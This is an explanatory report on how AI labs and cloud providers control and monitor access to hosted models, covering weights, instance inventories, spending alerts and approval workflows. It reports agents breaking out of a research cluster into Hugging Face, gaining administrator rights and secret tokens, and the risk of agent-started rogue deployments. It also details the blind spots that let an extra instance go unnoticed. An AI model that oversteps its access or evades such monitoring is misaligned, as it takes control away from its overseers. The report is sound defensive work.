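# Access controls and monitoring for AI models hosted in the cloud at large technology companies

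## What a hosted model instance is and who can reach it

Access control for hosted AI models determines who may start a large AI model on cloud servers, use it, or read its weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. Monitoring means that a security team records what people and programs do with the models and looks for unapproved activity. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and a few others run many copies of AI models at once for paying customers, research and their own staff, often in data centres owned by another company. Much of the work is ordinary cloud security, but the weights are an unusual asset because whoever holds the file can run the model.

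As OpenAI pointed out in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, model weights are of little use unless they run online. Companies therefore have to keep them on servers that take requests from the internet, as well as on the research machines where staff train new models. Attackers can target both sets of machines and the credentials that give access to them.

A model instance is one running copy of the model, loaded on servers, that answers requests. Distinguishing it from the model file matters because someone can steal the file without touching any instance, or run an extra instance without the file leaving the company.

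### From stored file to running copy

Training produces checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at particular moments, and one model family can have a great many. A checkpoint does nothing until it is loaded and run as an instance. To start an instance, a person or program first requests servers with accelerators, the chips (GPUs or TPUs) that run models. Software on those servers loads the weights from storage onto the accelerators, usually spreading a large model over several chips. A serving program then opens a network address, called an endpoint, where users and other programs can send prompts and get answers.

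Cloud engineers divide these steps between a control plane and a data plane, a split that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes in *Control planes and data planes*. The control plane consists of the administrative interfaces through which people create, change, list and delete resources. Launching a server is a control-plane action in which the cloud finds a physical machine with room, attaches network and storage, generates credentials and applies firewall rules. The data plane carries out the work itself, including running the server and reading stored files.

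Reading a checkpoint is therefore a data-plane event, and a new instance's read at start-up can look much like a thief's. Starting a server is a control-plane event, so a team that records only control-plane actions would see new servers but could miss someone copying the weights.

In a research cluster, the servers usually exist already, and a job scheduler decides which work runs on which machines. OpenAI uses Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system, as its scheduler, according to the company's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). A researcher who submits a job to such a cluster may start a model instance without requesting any new servers from the cloud company. The scheduler's records then show the launch, but the cloud account may show nothing unusual.

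### Accounts, identities and keys

Servers and storage belong to an administrative container, which AWS calls an account and Google calls a project. Google Cloud's *About resource hierarchy* describes a company's structure as one organization at the top, optional folders for departments or teams, and projects at the bottom that hold the machines and files. Each level inherits permissions from the levels above it, so an engineer with a storage role on a department's folder has that role in every project beneath it, including projects created after the role was granted.

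When a company first sets up an organization, Google by default lets everyone in the company's domain create projects and billing accounts, and whoever creates a project becomes its owner. Accounts the company manages must create their projects inside an organization, where administrators can see them. Google argues that this visibility prevents "shadow projects", but people on its free trial or free tier can create projects that belong to no organization, so an employee who signs up with a private address can work outside the employer's view.

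People normally sign in through an identity provider, a central system that checks who they are and confirms their identity to other systems. Programs instead use a service account, which is an identity for software. Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* explains that a program signed in as a service account can reach everything that account may reach. Google Cloud also allows people and other service accounts to sign in as a service account, which is called impersonation. A list of who can read a checkpoint therefore needs to include everyone who can act as a service account with that permission, as well as the people who have the permission themselves.

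API keys are even cruder. A key is a secret string that a program sends with each request, and the endpoint accepts the request if the string is valid, regardless of who sent it. The record will show the key's owner, who may not be the person who typed the prompt.

### A lab's own research cluster

"Reaching" an instance can mean sending it prompts, signing in to the servers it runs on, reading what other people have sent it, or shutting it down. Which of these a person can do depends a good deal on where the instance runs.

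Researchers have the broadest access in a research cluster because their experiments require it. OpenAI described its own set-up in unusual detail in June 2024, though it may have changed since. The company ran its research on Microsoft's Azure cloud, used Microsoft's Entra ID as its identity provider, and built an internal service called AccessManager to route access requests to the right approvers. Access to storage holding model weights required more than one approver, and sensitive grants expired unless someone renewed them. OpenAI also acknowledged that research sometimes needs exceptions, with other controls to compensate, but outsiders can't tell how common those exceptions are.

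Operations staff are the next group with access, because they run the cluster. At OpenAI, one fleet team manages the Kubernetes clusters for both training and the models customers use, according to *Scaling Multi-Node GPU Inference on Google Cloud with Kubernetes*, ZenML's summary of a 2026 talk by two of the team's engineers. Some of the chips in those clusters belong to outside providers, including Google Cloud. The providers' technicians maintain the hardware, so they are also possible insiders, even if they never hold an OpenAI login. Customers have no legitimate reason to access a research cluster.

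An AI agent is a model that takes actions through tools, such as running code. An agent that works under a researcher's login can reach whatever the researcher can, and unless the company gives the agent its own identity, the records will show the researcher's name. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analyzed the hazards for a generic AI company whose agents can write to code and infrastructure, and potentially to their own training and evaluation pipelines. They assumed that a human ordinarily reviews an agent's code before it goes in and usually approves commands outside a permitted list, but they did not assume that every agent runs under restrictions. They built this composite company from public documents, so the paper is evidence of what a sensible outsider would expect and doesn't establish what any particular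 lab does.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it responded by pausing its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could access the internet. So research clusters hold working instances that can act on other systems, as well as models in training. OpenAI also disclosed that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments of frontier models and on its frontier reinforcement-learning runs (training by trial and reward), which it considered the riskiest, and had not covered every run that used tools.

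*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), recommends treating the AI system as an untrusted insider, subject to access controls like an employee. It also recommends reducing the number of staff who can access the model weights on their own. Researchers would do their normal work through interfaces that don't give them the weights file, and engineers would then harden those interfaces.

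### A product that serves customers

Customers of a product such as ChatGPT or a lab's paid API can reach only the endpoint. They can send prompts within the lab's limits, but they cannot read the weights or sign in to a server. Their AI agents reach the endpoint the same way, using the customer's key, and the lab may find it hard to distinguish an agent's request from that of any other program.

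The lab's operations staff and misuse investigators have deeper access, as do, to some degree, technicians at the cloud company that owns the machines. Researchers should rarely need access to production servers. But where a single team runs the clusters for research and for customers, as at OpenAI, much of the separation between the two depends on someone keeping permissions correct. This also applies to the lab's internal agents, since an agent with an operations engineer's permissions can do to a production instance what the engineer can do.

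### A lab's model on another company's cloud

Many customers use a lab's model through a cloud company they already pay. In these cases, knowing the model's name does very little to establish who can reach it.

Model providers have no access to the accounts that host their models on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for AI models. According to AWS's *Data protection*, each region has one deployment account per provider, which the Bedrock team owns and runs. AWS makes a full copy of the provider's software in that account. Because the provider cannot access the account, it cannot see the logs or customers' prompts. Working for Anthropic therefore does not give a researcher access to a Claude instance on Bedrock.

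AWS says that its own operators cannot sign in either. Bedrock runs on an engine called Mantle. *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* says that the engine leaves out the usual tools for logging in to a server, allows only signed software updates, and uses attestation (cryptographic proof of which software a server is running) for the services that handle weights. *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* extends the claim of no operator access to every model on the service.

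There are exceptions for some of the most capable models. AWS stores all prompts and answers for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may read those that an automated classifier flags, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS's *Data retention* describes a broader review, in which staff may read any request, and adds that customers must opt in before using these models. AWS does not send the material to Anthropic. "Zero operator access" fairly describes the machines that run the model, if AWS's account is accurate, but AWS employees can still read some of what customers write to these models.

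Azure hosts models under two arrangements. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself, and OpenAI cannot see the prompts. Authorized Microsoft employees may read prompts that abuse monitoring has flagged or that form part of a suspicious pattern, but they must use specially secured computers and get a team manager's approval for each period of access. Claude also runs on Azure servers, and customers sign in through Entra ID, but Anthropic operates the model and processes the data, according to Microsoft and to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. InfoQ (2026) quoted an engineer who, given this difference, expected German companies to approve OpenAI's models much more easily than Claude.

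Anthropic's staff therefore operate Claude on Azure but have no operator access to it on AWS. On both platforms, the customer decides which of its own employees and agents may use the model, and it can undermine much of the provider's security by sharing access keys carelessly.

### Four ways it goes wrong

People tend to confuse four quite different events when they talk about a model "getting out". Suppose a company has one unreleased model and has approved a single instance of it for a team of testers.

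A researcher with permission to read the checkpoint could copy it to a server outside the company. The approved instance would keep running, and nothing would be missing from storage. The relevant controls are tight permissions on the file, two-party authorization (a second person must approve the access) and limits on how fast data may leave the network. They have to work before the weights leave the network, because the company cannot shut down a copy on someone else's hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that stolen weights might run without any of the developer's safeguards. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, raises the possibility that thieves could remove the safeguards and pass the model on.

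An engineer, or an agent with the engineer's permissions, could start a second instance of a model on spare accelerators in the research cluster. Limits on outgoing data may never be triggered, since the weights have not been sent out. METR, which evaluates AI models, uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It helps to restrict who may launch a model and to compare what is running against a list of approved instances. Customers of cloud services need the same restriction. AWS, for example, has a specific permission for importing a model with custom weights into Bedrock, which a company can withhold from most of its staff.

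The third case is unapproved use of an existing, approved instance. For example, a tester pastes an API key into a shared document, and a colleague in the sales department starts using the model. A list of running instances won't reveal the problem, because the instance itself is approved. The company needs individual sign-in instead of shared keys, credentials that expire quickly, and an invocation log (a record of requests to the model), where someone might notice the sales department's questions.

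An instance can also keep running after testing ends because nobody turns it off. The tester who asked for it may leave the company. On Google Cloud, the project stays active because it belongs to the organization, not the employee. Google presents this as an advantage, and it usually is. A fault in the control plane won't stop the instance either. AWS's *Static stability* explains that existing resources keep working even when nobody can create, change or delete anything. Expiring access grants like OpenAI's would not solve the problem, because when a grant lapses, the tester loses access but the instance keeps running. The instance itself needs an end date and a named owner who must renew it or let it stop.

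## Keeping a complete list of running model instances

A security team can't protect or shut down an instance it doesn't know about, so its first job is to list everything that is running. This is hard in a company with thousands of instances, because staff and programs start and stop models all day, and the evidence of each launch sits in several systems that different teams run.

### Why an instance goes unnoticed

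Most unlisted instances have ordinary causes. An employee who finds the approval process slow may use a private cloud account, which the company's inventory will never include. The company can also lose track of an account that started inside its organization. When a member account leaves an organization on AWS, its budget tracks only costs incurred after it leaves, and AWS sends no notice of the change.

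Other instances keep running after their owner has changed teams or left. Colleagues who come across one can't tell whether anyone still needs it. They would get into trouble for stopping another team's experiment by mistake, but not for leaving it running.

An old checkpoint that answers a few requests a week is easy to overlook because many legitimate models are also nearly idle. *C2CServe* (2026), a paper on serving many models from shared chips, analyzed three weeks of Alibaba's records covering 89 models and found that 83% of the models were active in fewer than 20% of hours. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026) describes a commercial platform with over 1,000 model instances and over 10,000 GPUs, where four groups of models received 88.58% of the requests. OpenAI reported that it had shut down every workload for one family of internal models by July 23, 2026, but then found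 another low-traffic checkpoint, which it shut down on July 29.

Some platforms unload idle models to free up chips, then reload the weights when a request arrives. If a model is loaded only a fifth of the time, a single check at a random hour has an 80% chance of missing it. The list therefore has to include anything that can start an instance on demand, as well as the instances currently loaded.

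Many companies first learn about a forgotten server from the bill. Prepaid or free credits remove that warning because they cover the server's cost, so the amount due stays at zero. Some of the alerts that cloud companies provide have a similar weakness. AWS Cost Anomaly Detection, which emails customers about unusual spending, uses costs after discounts, according to AWS, so a heavy discount shrinks the increase it is meant to detect. In AWS Budgets, a separate service, customers can choose whether to count credits. A team that relies on credits should exclude them so that the budget shows the underlying cost.

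Finally, a company may use so much computing power that an increase doesn't stand out. This was a large part of what went wrong at METR.

### METR's stolen key

METR (2026) published a detailed account of a theft it failed to notice for weeks. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal EC2 instance, a server rented from AWS outside METR's systems. The researcher had deliberately made the server reachable from the internet, behind a Google sign-in. A fault in the application left it open to anyone for several days, and an attacker took an API key for METR's general account with a model developer.

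The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to METR's more sensitive data. But the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR lost no money, because the developer had given it the credits for free.

METR gave three reasons why nobody noticed:

- Its staff were used to evaluations that consume enormous numbers of tokens, the units of text that models process. They were also used to strange error messages about exceeding the rate limit (the cap on how fast an account may send requests), many of which were spurious.
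- The internal usage dashboard did not show all users the data on rate-limited requests, even when such requests were occurring.
- METR wasn't paying, so there was no natural ceiling on spending, and at the time it had no way to put a spending limit on a key like this one.

METR could fix its dashboard and ask for spending limits. The first reason is harder to deal with because METR routinely uses models heavily and irregularly.

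Staff eventually recognized that the increase was not part of an evaluation and traced it to the personal server. They revoked all of the researcher's access, stopped the server and copied its disk for investigation, replaced every credential on it, and copied and wiped the researcher's laptop. They also alerted the model developer. METR and its security consultant, Calif, found no compromise beyond the one key. METR did not explain what prompted the discovery, although that would have been more useful to other companies than the rest of the account.

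METR then clarified its rules for employees and contractors, particularly about putting its credentials or data on machines it does not own. Researchers who want to put an application on the public internet now go through a formal security review. METR also widened its monitoring, worked to remove "noise" alerts, and added spending alerts to keys where it could. Later, as part of more general improvements, it made credentials expire sooner and began monitoring for unusual use of API keys.

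The attacker sent requests to the developer's public endpoints rather than starting a new model instance. The unlisted machine was the researcher's server, which METR's cloud inventory could not have included. METR's network records probably wouldn't have helped either, since the attacker could reach the developer without passing through METR's network. Only the usage figures for METR's account were certain to show the theft. The ban on keeping METR credentials on outside machines is therefore the most useful of the changes, because it moves work back to places where METR has records.

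A small customer would have found the problem much easier to spot. Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, reported on three developers in Mexico who normally spent about $180 a month on AI. In February 2026, someone allegedly stole their key and ran up about $82,000 in two days. Against a normal bill of about $6 a day, even a crude alert would have caught the increase, although not necessarily before much of the money had been spent.

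### When a spending alert fires

METR's $600,000, spread evenly over 21 days, comes to about $28,600 a day. METR has not published its normal usage, so the figures below use an assumed baseline.

If an organization normally uses about $20,000 of model time a day, with little variation, the theft raises the total to $48,600, and almost any daily alert fires on the first day. An alert set at 50% above normal would still fire if normal use were as high as about $57,000 a day. Above that, the stolen use is too small a share of the total to trigger it.

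Somebody also has to respond to the alert quickly. Suppose it fires when a day's use is more than 50% above the average of the previous seven days. It fires on the first four days of the theft. By the fifth day, the stolen use has raised the average so much that the alert stops, and anyone who ignored the first four alerts may conclude that the problem went away.

Legitimate bursts of usage make spending alerts even less reliable. Suppose the organization now spends $20,000 on quiet days but runs a large evaluation every third day, which raises that day's total to $80,000. The average is $40,000 a day. The table compares five possible alerts over a 30-day month in which a theft starts on the first day and lasts 21 days.

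| Alert fires when use is | Without the theft | During the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Over $30,000 in a day | Fires on all 10 evaluation days | Fires every day |
| Over $90,000 in a day | Never fires | Fires on evaluation days only |
| Over $124,900 in a day (three standard deviations above average) | Never fires | Never fires |
| Over $1.25 million in the month | Never fires | Fires on day 19, when the thief has used about $543,000 |
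| Over $15,000 a day more than quiet-day use and registered evaluations explain | Never fires | Fires every day |

The $30,000 alert catches the theft, but every evaluation also sets it off, so staff have learned to ignore it. The $90,000 alert fires only on evaluation days, when staff have an innocent explanation for it. The third alert, which uses a standard statistical rule, fails completely because the evaluations make the normal range so wide.

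The last alert works because it subtracts the expected usage of evaluations from total usage before checking for anomalies. Each team registers an evaluation in advance with an estimate of its usage. The estimate can be rough; for a $60,000 evaluation, the alert still works if the estimate is off by 20% in either direction. If METR's staff had been able to compare usage with a schedule of evaluations, they might have noticed $28,600 a day of usage that matched none of them.

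Real alerts also arrive late. Cost Anomaly Detection runs about three times a day on data that can be 24 hours old, and a 24-hour delay at METR's rate would cost another $28,600. AWS (2025) announced in November 2025 that the service now compares rolling 24-hour periods with equivalent periods on earlier days, which works better for workloads that differ between morning and evening. According to AWS, AWS Budgets refreshes up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. Terra, a biomedical research platform, tells its users in *How to set up and use Google Cloud budget alerts* that Google Cloud takes at least 24 hours, and sometimes a few days, to report use. A three-day lag at METR's rate would cost about $86,000.

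AWS's tools for monitoring spending have two gaps. Cost Anomaly Detection does not cover models from other companies, such as Claude on Bedrock, because AWS bills them through its marketplace. A customer who relies on it alone would get no warning of unusual spending on those models. AWS directs customers to Budgets for those charges, but Budgets sends an alert about actual spending only once per budget period. If a large evaluation exceeds a monthly budget's alert threshold on the tenth, that budget will not send another alert for a theft on the fifteenth.

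Unusual spending is easier to spot when costs are tracked in smaller units. On a key that normally uses $500 a day, METR's theft would appear as a 57-fold increase. AWS offers managed monitors that track costs by account, team or business unit, and says they add new accounts and tag values automatically. Terra notes that a Google Cloud budget alert cannot identify one person's spending in a shared project, so a team that wants alerts by person has to give each person a separate project.

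### Why totals hide a small instance

A thief who resells access to a model may use hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but running one extra copy takes far less. A copy on 8 accelerators in a fleet of 20,000 would use 0.04% of capacity. If the number of accelerators in use varies from day to day by 1% of the fleet, that is 200 accelerators, or 25 times as many as the copy uses.

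Waiting for more data hardly helps. If the 1% is a standard deviation, each day's variation is independent, and the fleet never grows, the team would need to average 5,625 days of readings, more than 15 years, before an extra 8 accelerators stood out by three standard deviations. The instance would have to use 600 accelerators to stand out that much on a single day.

Utilization in real fleets varies by much more than 1%. On the platform described in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, GPU utilization falls from 74.8% in the daytime to 61.4% on weekday nights. In a fleet of 20,000 accelerators, that difference equals 2,680 accelerators. Adding up demand across models also hides changes. In the Alibaba records, one model's peak often coincided with another's idle period, so total demand was smoother than demand for each model.

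Spending totals are no better at revealing the extra instance. At an assumed price of $3 per accelerator-hour, it costs $576 a day, about a fiftieth of what METR's thief used, so an alert set to catch a theft of that size would miss it.

Even a small instance can matter a great deal, because it might be running an unreleased model with its safeguards off, or agents might have started it themselves. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes its finding that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment.

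Checking each accelerator individually avoids the problem. No chip that the scheduler lists as free should have a model loaded, so if sensors detect a loaded model on 8 such chips, the discrepancy is clear whatever the size of the fleet.

Electricity use can help identify running instances because it falls much less than traffic does. On the same commercial platform, requests on weekday nights fall to 17.6% of their daytime level, while GPU power stays at 80.0%. A search based on requests alone would therefore miss machines that power and memory readings would reveal.

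### Comparing the records

No single system has a complete list of running model instances, so the security team has to compare several, each with different gaps. One is the model registry, the company's catalogue of checkpoints and the places where staff are allowed to run them.

| Record | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler's jobs | Work that someone submitted to a research cluster | Servers started outside the cluster |
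| Cloud asset inventory | Servers and endpoints in the company's own accounts | Personal accounts, unsupported types of resource, short-lived instances |
| Billing and usage | Accounts and keys that consume a service | The person behind a shared key, the last day's use |
| Accelerator telemetry | Chips that hold a model or are doing work | Which model it is, chips on someone else's machines |
| Network records | Machines that receive and answer requests | Traffic that never crosses the company's network |
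| Model registry | Approved checkpoints and deployments | Anything that nobody registered |

The cloud asset inventory has gaps that change from month to month, even though it looks like the obvious starting point. AWS Config, for example, records the resources in a customer's AWS accounts. AWS (2026) announced support for endpoints and clusters in SageMaker, its service for training and hosting models, only on June 3, 2026. A company that relied on AWS Config in May would have had an inventory without the endpoints where its SageMaker models were running. On September 2, AWS (2026) added another 60 types of resource, including some in Bedrock and SageMaker.

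When AWS adds support for a resource type, customers who record all types get it automatically, but those who chose particular types have to update their selection. Some regions support only a subset of types, according to AWS, so the same instance might appear in one region's inventory and be absent from another's. AWS can list resources across accounts and regions, but each request covers only one type, according to AWS's *ListAggregateDiscoveredResources*, so a team that forgets to request SageMaker endpoints won't get them.

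Google's Cloud Asset Inventory receives most updates within minutes. However, it synchronizes with Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and hosting models, every 7 hours, and the history for Vertex AI may be incomplete, according to Google Cloud's *Asset types*. An instance that runs for 3 hours could start and finish between two updates. The inventory keeps a history of changes for up to 35 days, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Asset Inventory の概要*, so a team that wants to look further back must save its own copies.

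Before comparing records, the team needs to decide what counts as one entry. A model spread over 8 accelerators is one instance. A customer service that runs 40 identical copies of a model has 40 instances, but they can share one registration. Each entry should list the checkpoint, machines, account or cluster, endpoint, owner, purpose, start date and expiry date. The company's launch software should put the same deployment number on the scheduler's job, the cloud server and the registry entry. Otherwise, the team has to match records by machine name and time, which is slow and leads to errors when one machine runs several jobs in a day.

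A program can compare scheduler jobs and accelerator telemetry every hour, because both are available almost immediately. Billing and some inventory records arrive later, so the team can check those daily. The team should allow for this delay before treating a missing record as suspicious, unless the instance holds a restricted checkpoint, in which case someone should investigate right away.

The kind of mismatch usually suggests where to start:

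- **Busy accelerators without a job.** A crashed job may have failed to release its chips, or someone may have started a model directly on the machine. The cluster's operators can tell which program is using the memory.
- **A job without a registry entry.** This is most often a researcher's quick test. The team contacts the person who submitted it and establishes which checkpoint it loaded.
- **A charge from an unknown account.** A department may have bought cloud services on its own, or an acquired company may have brought its accounts along. The finance team can usually find out who approved the payment.
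- **An endpoint that answers requests but appears in no inventory.** The inventory may lack that type of resource, in which case there could be others like it.
- **A registry entry with nothing running.** The owner may have stopped the instance without updating the registry, or the platform may have unloaded it and be ready to start it again.

A model instance running in an employee's personal cloud account may produce no mismatch, so the company has to look for other traces, such as expense claims for cloud services, connections from work laptops to unfamiliar cloud accounts, or use of a company key that doesn't match any internal job. An employee who pays privately and works from home on a private computer leaves very few of these traces, which is why the rule about credentials on outside machines matters so much.

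Someone must investigate every mismatch until the team has registered the instance to an owner, stopped it or corrected a faulty record. A guess such as "probably a test" is not enough to close the investigation. METR's staff had a plausible but wrong explanation for high usage throughout the three weeks.

People will stop resolving mismatches if the work becomes unmanageable. A fleet of 20,000 accelerators could hold 2,500 instances of 8 chips each. If 1% of them have a clerical mismatch on a given day, and each takes 20 minutes to resolve, the team spends over 8 hours a day on them. Most of the early effort should therefore go into making the launch software create correct records, so that the team has more time for real mismatches.

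### Tags, expiry dates and blocked projects

Companies can reduce the number of unlisted instances in a few ways, which differ mainly in when they act.

The mildest control is a rule that rejects cloud resources without an owner tag. A tag (Google also uses the word "label") is a short piece of text attached to a resource, such as the owner's name or the project code. Tags make it much easier to divide up the bill and find someone to ask about a resource. But the rule only ensures that the owner tag isn't blank. A person can type anything into it, and it stays the same when the owner changes jobs or leaves, so the team should check owner tags against the current staff directory.

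With automatic expiry, each instance stops unless its owner renews it, so forgotten instances don't keep running. The owner gets a warning beforehand. Long training runs and customer-facing services can have a longer expiry period or require a second person to confirm the stop. Owners may renew everything without thinking, so the renewal form should require them to state what the instance is for and show them how much it has been used.

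Stopping an instance may also not keep it stopped, because many systems automatically restart or replace instances. AWS Budgets can shut down servers when spending reaches a limit, but if a server belongs to an Auto Scaling group, which keeps a set number of servers running, the group restarts it or launches a replacement. AWS says the shutdown is ineffective unless a second action removes permissions from the role that the group uses. Kubernetes likewise replaces a stopped copy if its configuration still specifies one. Expiry therefore has to apply to the instruction that creates the instance, because otherwise the system will start the model again within minutes.

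Spending caps are a cruder form of automatic stop. Google Cloud's *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts* explains that ordinary budgets only send emails, though customers can use them to trigger their own automated responses. Google Cloud's newer spend caps restrict further paid use of a service once it reaches the limit. *Manage spend cap budgets* says that these caps count estimated costs before savings and credits. Usage covered by free credits like METR's would therefore still count towards the cap, and the cap takes effect well before the cost appears in billing reports.

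The drawback of the caps is their narrow scope. During the public preview, a cap covers one service in one project for a month, IT Brief UK reported, and it does not delete resources or data. It cannot cover a folder, a whole organization or everything with a particular label. A cap makes sense for a researcher's test project, but on a service with paying customers it would cut them off in a busy month.

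The strictest option is to prevent staff from creating a cloud project, or using accelerators in one, until the project has a registered owner and purpose. This prevents unlisted projects from starting, whereas tags and expiry dates only help afterwards. It also slows legitimate research, and if approval takes a week, some researchers will use a credit card to rent computing elsewhere. Registration should take minutes for ordinary work, with human review only for restricted checkpoints or large numbers of chips.

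Blocking also doesn't prevent unapproved instances within registered projects. For example, a researcher whose approved project has 64 accelerators can load an old checkpoint on 8 of them, and the project's registration will still look normal.

Most large companies should block unregistered projects wherever staff can reach unreleased weights, and put an expiry date on every instance, including those in approved projects. They should also require tags, which make both measures easier to run but are a weak control by themselves. The daily comparison is still necessary because exceptions accumulate and the launch software will sometimes fail to register instances it starts.

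## Deciding who and what may start a model or read its weights

Permissions can prevent people from starting new instances, which even a complete list of running instances can't do. A company should grant permission to launch a model separately from permission to read its weights. Most people who need a running model don't need to read its weights, because a launch service can load them and provide an endpoint. Only a small group has to read the weights directly, such as researchers who study a model's internal workings or engineers who repair damaged checkpoints.

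### An access request from login to expiry

Suppose a researcher needs to examine one unreleased checkpoint for an afternoon. She sends a request to the company's access system, which asks her to sign in and touch a hardware key, a small device plugged into her laptop. The key generates a new response for each login, and the response works only at the real login page's address, so a fake page that could collect a password or a code from a phone gets nothing reusable from the key. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), any employee who needs access to model weights must use a hardware key. An employee who loses the key can miss a day's work if the company hasn't issued a spare.

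The system also checks that the request comes from a laptop the company manages, with current updates and working security software, so a thief can't use her stolen login on another machine. But if her laptop has missed an update, she can't get in until someone fixes it.

A device check does little good if the approved laptop is running malware. Software allowlisting reduces that risk by letting the laptop run only programs on an approved list. Anthropic uses it on company devices and says it blocks less sophisticated malware when combined with software that detects attacks. Researchers probably find this the most irritating of the controls, because they constantly install new tools and someone has to approve each one. It also protects them less than it protects an accountant, because they need Python, and a laptop that is allowed to run Python will run almost any Python script.

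Next, the system looks up the researcher's role. Someone who studies model internals may request a checkpoint, but the system refuses a salesperson's request without involving an approver. The role should only make the researcher eligible to ask, because standing access would make the remaining steps pointless. This check usually causes no delay, but roles go out of date when people change teams, and a researcher on a new project may wait days for someone to correct her role.

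She then states which checkpoint she needs, for which experiment and for how long. This step alone stops almost nobody, because a dishonest employee can type anything. But the approver can judge the stated purpose, and investigators can compare it with what she actually did. A form that requires the number of a registered experiment is much more useful than an empty text box, and takes about a minute to fill in.

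A second person must now approve the request. At Anthropic, software enforces this at the time of the request. An attacker who controls one account therefore can't get the weights without also deceiving or compromising a colleague. The rule can still fail if two employees collude or the approver is careless. The approver should know the project well enough to recognize an unusual request, should sign in with a separate hardware key, and should not report to the person asking.

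Finally, the system issues the researcher a credential that can read one checkpoint and expires after, say, four hours, so nobody has to remember to remove her access. Someone who steals the credential a week later can't use it, but expiry can't recover a copy of the checkpoint that the researcher made during the four hours.

### What the procedure buys and what it costs

Suppose a company has 40 researchers who each need to read model weights twice a week, for four hours at a time. If their access is permanent, an attacker who takes over any of their accounts can read the weights immediately, at any hour. If they instead use credentials that expire after four hours, they have a total of 320 hours of access a week, so on average fewer than two of them have access at any moment. If they do all this work in the same 40 office hours, an average of eight have access during those hours and none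 do for the rest of the week.

An attacker who takes over an account without access has to submit a request, which a colleague will see. Anthropic also says that the security team has less to watch when fewer people have access at once.

The main drawback of requiring approval is the wait. The researchers make 80 requests a week. If an approver answers in 15 minutes, they lose 20 hours a week between them, or half an hour each. If the only approver lives in another time zone and takes five hours, they lose 400 hours, or ten hours each, and will look for ways around the system. The easiest improvement is therefore a rota of approvers who cover the hours when researchers work.

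Credentials that last longer also reduce the waiting. Issuing them for a week would halve the requests to 40, but a researcher who needed access for eight hours would have it for 168. Choosing one period for every checkpoint would be a mistake, because an old model that customers already use doesn't need the same limit as an unreleased model that is good at hacking.

If a customer-facing service fails at night and no approver answers, an engineer should be able to get emergency access without approval, with an alert sent to the security team and a review the next morning. The team should count how often this happens, because weekly use would mean that engineers are routinely bypassing approval. Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among its next steps in 2025, so it had some at the time.

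A request to launch a model can follow the same steps with fewer delays. The system can automatically approve a released model on an ordinary research cluster. It should require a second person's approval for an unreleased checkpoint, a very large number of accelerators, or a launch with safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could measure what they could do. There are good reasons to run such tests, but permission to launch a model shouldn't automatically include permission to remove its safeguards.

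### Service accounts and the code behind them

A training run can last three weeks, and nobody can touch a hardware key every four hours for that long. Long jobs and customer-facing services therefore read weights through service accounts, which bypass the checks designed for people, such as inspecting the user's laptop and requiring a touch on a hardware key.

The company has to replace those checks with others. The cloud platform can give each job a short-lived credential based on which job it is and where it runs, and renew it automatically until the job ends. No one then needs to store a permanent key in a file, where a person or an agent might find it. Each service account should be able to read only the checkpoints its job needs. A shared account such as "research-reader" is easier to manage, but a fault in any program that uses it exposes every checkpoint the account can read.

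Cluster administrators can often use the credentials of the programs on the cluster, which gives them more access than their own permissions suggest. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents gained administrator rights on one of OpenAI's research clusters on July 19, 2026, and also obtained tokens for the cloud services that store secrets and manage identities. A list of who can read the weights should therefore include the administrators of any cluster where a job reads them.

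The list of who can read a model's weights should also include people who can change the code of the job that serves it. An engineer who can do this may be able to make the program copy the weights without submitting an access request. Access approval and code review therefore have to be equally strict, or someone could get the weights through the weaker one. For code repositories that hold weights or security infrastructure, Anthropic requires extra reviews on some changes, cryptographic signatures on all changes, and named teams as owners of the critical parts. It uses its Claude models to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This saves time, but it also gives an AI model some influence over the controls that contain AI models.

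The rules of the access system are code or settings too, and someone has to own them. Carlucci and colleagues found plenty of published detail about the controls that enforce access but could not establish who writes the policy behind them. They noted that companies may have such owners and not disclose them. They worry that access will loosen gradually, because a reviewer judges one change at a time, and fifty small exceptions can each look reasonable but together give half the company access. They also found a named authority that could expand the set of places where a model is deployed, temporarily and before an audit, but no named authority that could reduce it.

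Separating research from production limits the damage when an access control fails. The two should have different cloud accounts, service accounts and encryption keys. A finished checkpoint moves into production through a release process, and production servers read weights only from the production store. An attacker who breaks into a customer endpoint then can't reach unreleased checkpoints, and a researcher's faulty script can't reach customers' prompts. The drawbacks are that the company stores some weights twice and researchers have to reproduce customers' problems without touching the servers where they occurred.

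A package store or login system that serves both sides can undo this separation by connecting them. OpenAI's agents used a shared package service inside its research infrastructure. When OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, it removed a shared credential from the workloads that used it, which closed one route. About two days later, agents exploited a different weakness to reach the internet through the service again. Removing the credential was right, but restricting permissions on a service doesn't help much if the service itself has serious flaws.

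### What the companies say they require

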